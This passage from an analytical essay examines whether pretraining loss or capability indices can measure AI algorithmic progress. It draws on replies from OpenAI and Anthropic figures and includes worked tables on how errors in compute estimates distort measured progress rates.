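The change is striking, but the chart doesn't show training compute, so it can't establish a sevenfold increase in the rate of algorithmic progress. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same losses plotted against compute. If OpenAI began training much larger models in 2026, the loss would also have dropped faster.

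Even with the compute figures, we would need to know the shape of the old method's scaling curve. Suppose the part of the loss above the floor falls as compute to the power −0.093, which Gundlach and colleagues found for small Transformers on a different kind of text. The compute an unchanged method would need to get from 0.91 to 0.76 then depends on the floor:

| Assumed floor | Compute needed to go from 0.91 to 0.76 |
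|---|---|
| None | 7 times as much |
| 0.5 | 130 times as much |
| 0.6 | 1,200 times as much |

Part of the change in slope could also come from a change in the tokenizer, which splits code into tokens. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for such a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer divides the same code into 5 percent fewer tokens, an equally good model has a loss of 0.96 per token instead of 0.91. The chart would then understate progress before 2026 and exaggerate the later acceleration. Mowshowitz also reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher, suspects the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits the sample of code is small.

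Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but argues that it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The first is that it leaves out reinforcement learning.

Kaplan compared losses with scores on Anthropic's capability index. The following figures come from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of his reply:

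| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

o1 scores 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o, more than a year's progress at the rate Ho and colleagues found, but the two models have the same loss. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but scores below o1 and o3. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly the same loss, but their index scores are 130, 133 and 140.

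Kaplan's second objection is that a developer can shift the loss by changing the training setup or the format of the test. His third is that a policy limiting loss would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous.

The two measures also differ on when progress was fast. The loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so Mowshowitz concludes that nearly all of the company's progress in that period came from later stages of training and the shift to reasoning models. The combined benchmark scale shows the best models improving quickly over much of the same period.

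Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* tried to estimate how much progress a loss curve misses. It used models whose weights anyone can download, so Ivanov could measure their losses on the same text. Among reasoning models with the same pretraining loss, scores on Epoch's index rose 52 percent as fast as the scores of the best open models (95 percent confidence interval 35 to 75 percent). The result changed little with the type of text. If it also holds for closed models, which Ivanov doubts anyone can assume, pretraining loss misses roughly half of recent progress. That half includes gains from better methods, more reinforcement learning and more compute used to run the models.

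It is also unclear in advance what a model with a given loss will be able to do. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as objecting that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale.

Companies can't yet compare their losses directly, because each tests on its own code. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) points out that Pachocki's limits would depend on scores that each company measures privately. According to oaoage, Kaplan thinks only the slopes of the curves can be compared. Comparing slopes still requires some care, because the same improvement may lower the loss by different amounts on repetitive and unusual code.

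Loss has an advantage for measuring algorithmic progress because a company could match it to the compute used for pretraining alone. An index of test scores is closer to what people want from a model, but the scores depend on pretraining, later training and the compute used to run the model. Neither measure gives a rate of algorithmic progress without compute figures.

### When outsiders don't know the compute

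Kaplan also wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that were the most capable at the time, and Kaplan thinks public estimates have typically been too high. He still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both can be true because researchers also need compute for experiments to find better algorithms, and the figure for a final training run excludes those experiments.

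Estimates that are too high don't necessarily distort the measured rate of progress. What matters is whether the error changes from year to year. Suppose capability rises each year by as much as a 24-fold increase in compute would have achieved with unchanged algorithms. If training compute really grows fourfold a year, algorithms contribute a factor of 24/4, or six. Three kinds of mistaken estimate give these results:

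| | Compute in year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Growth per year | Measured algorithmic gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True figures | 1 | 4 | 16 | 4 times | 6 times |
| Always twice too high | 2 | 8 | 32 | 4 times | 6 times |
| 2, 4, then 8 times too high | 2 | 16 | 128 | 8 times | 3 times |
| 8, 4, then 2 times too high | 8 | 16 | 32 | 2 times | 12 times |

A constant error cancels out, because the rate depends only on growth. If the overestimate doubles every year, the measured gain is half the true one, and after two years the analyst finds a ninefold gain instead of a 36-fold one. On a logarithmic scale, the share of progress credited to algorithms falls from 56 to 35 percent. If the overestimate shrinks, the measured gain is too large. (The table assumes that the analyst knows *k* from models whose compute is public. Wrong compute figures could distort *k* as well.)

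An analyst might count a company's chips and assume that a fixed share of them goes into the largest training run. This assumption could easily lead to a growing overestimate if the company gradually moves chips to experiments or to serving customers.

A constant error can still mislead when it affects only one company. In Ho and colleagues' equation, doubling a model's compute estimate lowers its *b* by 0.168 × ln 2, or about 0.12 units, which is almost five months of algorithmic progress at their central rate. A company whose compute was overestimated this much would seem to have worse algorithms than an equally good competitor with accurate figures.

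We therefore can't tell from Kaplan's remark that estimates have typically been too high whether to raise or lower the sixfold rate. If the overestimates grew, algorithms improved faster than the public data suggest, which would fit his claim that algorithms dominated. An upper limit of 10²⁶ operations for most of one year's models doesn't settle this either, because it isn't a growth rate.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public should be able to see how AI developers allocate their compute, and reports figures from the company. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that check partway through the assessment. Even accurate shares would not be enough to estimate algorithmic progress, which also requires the number of operations used to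 produce each model.
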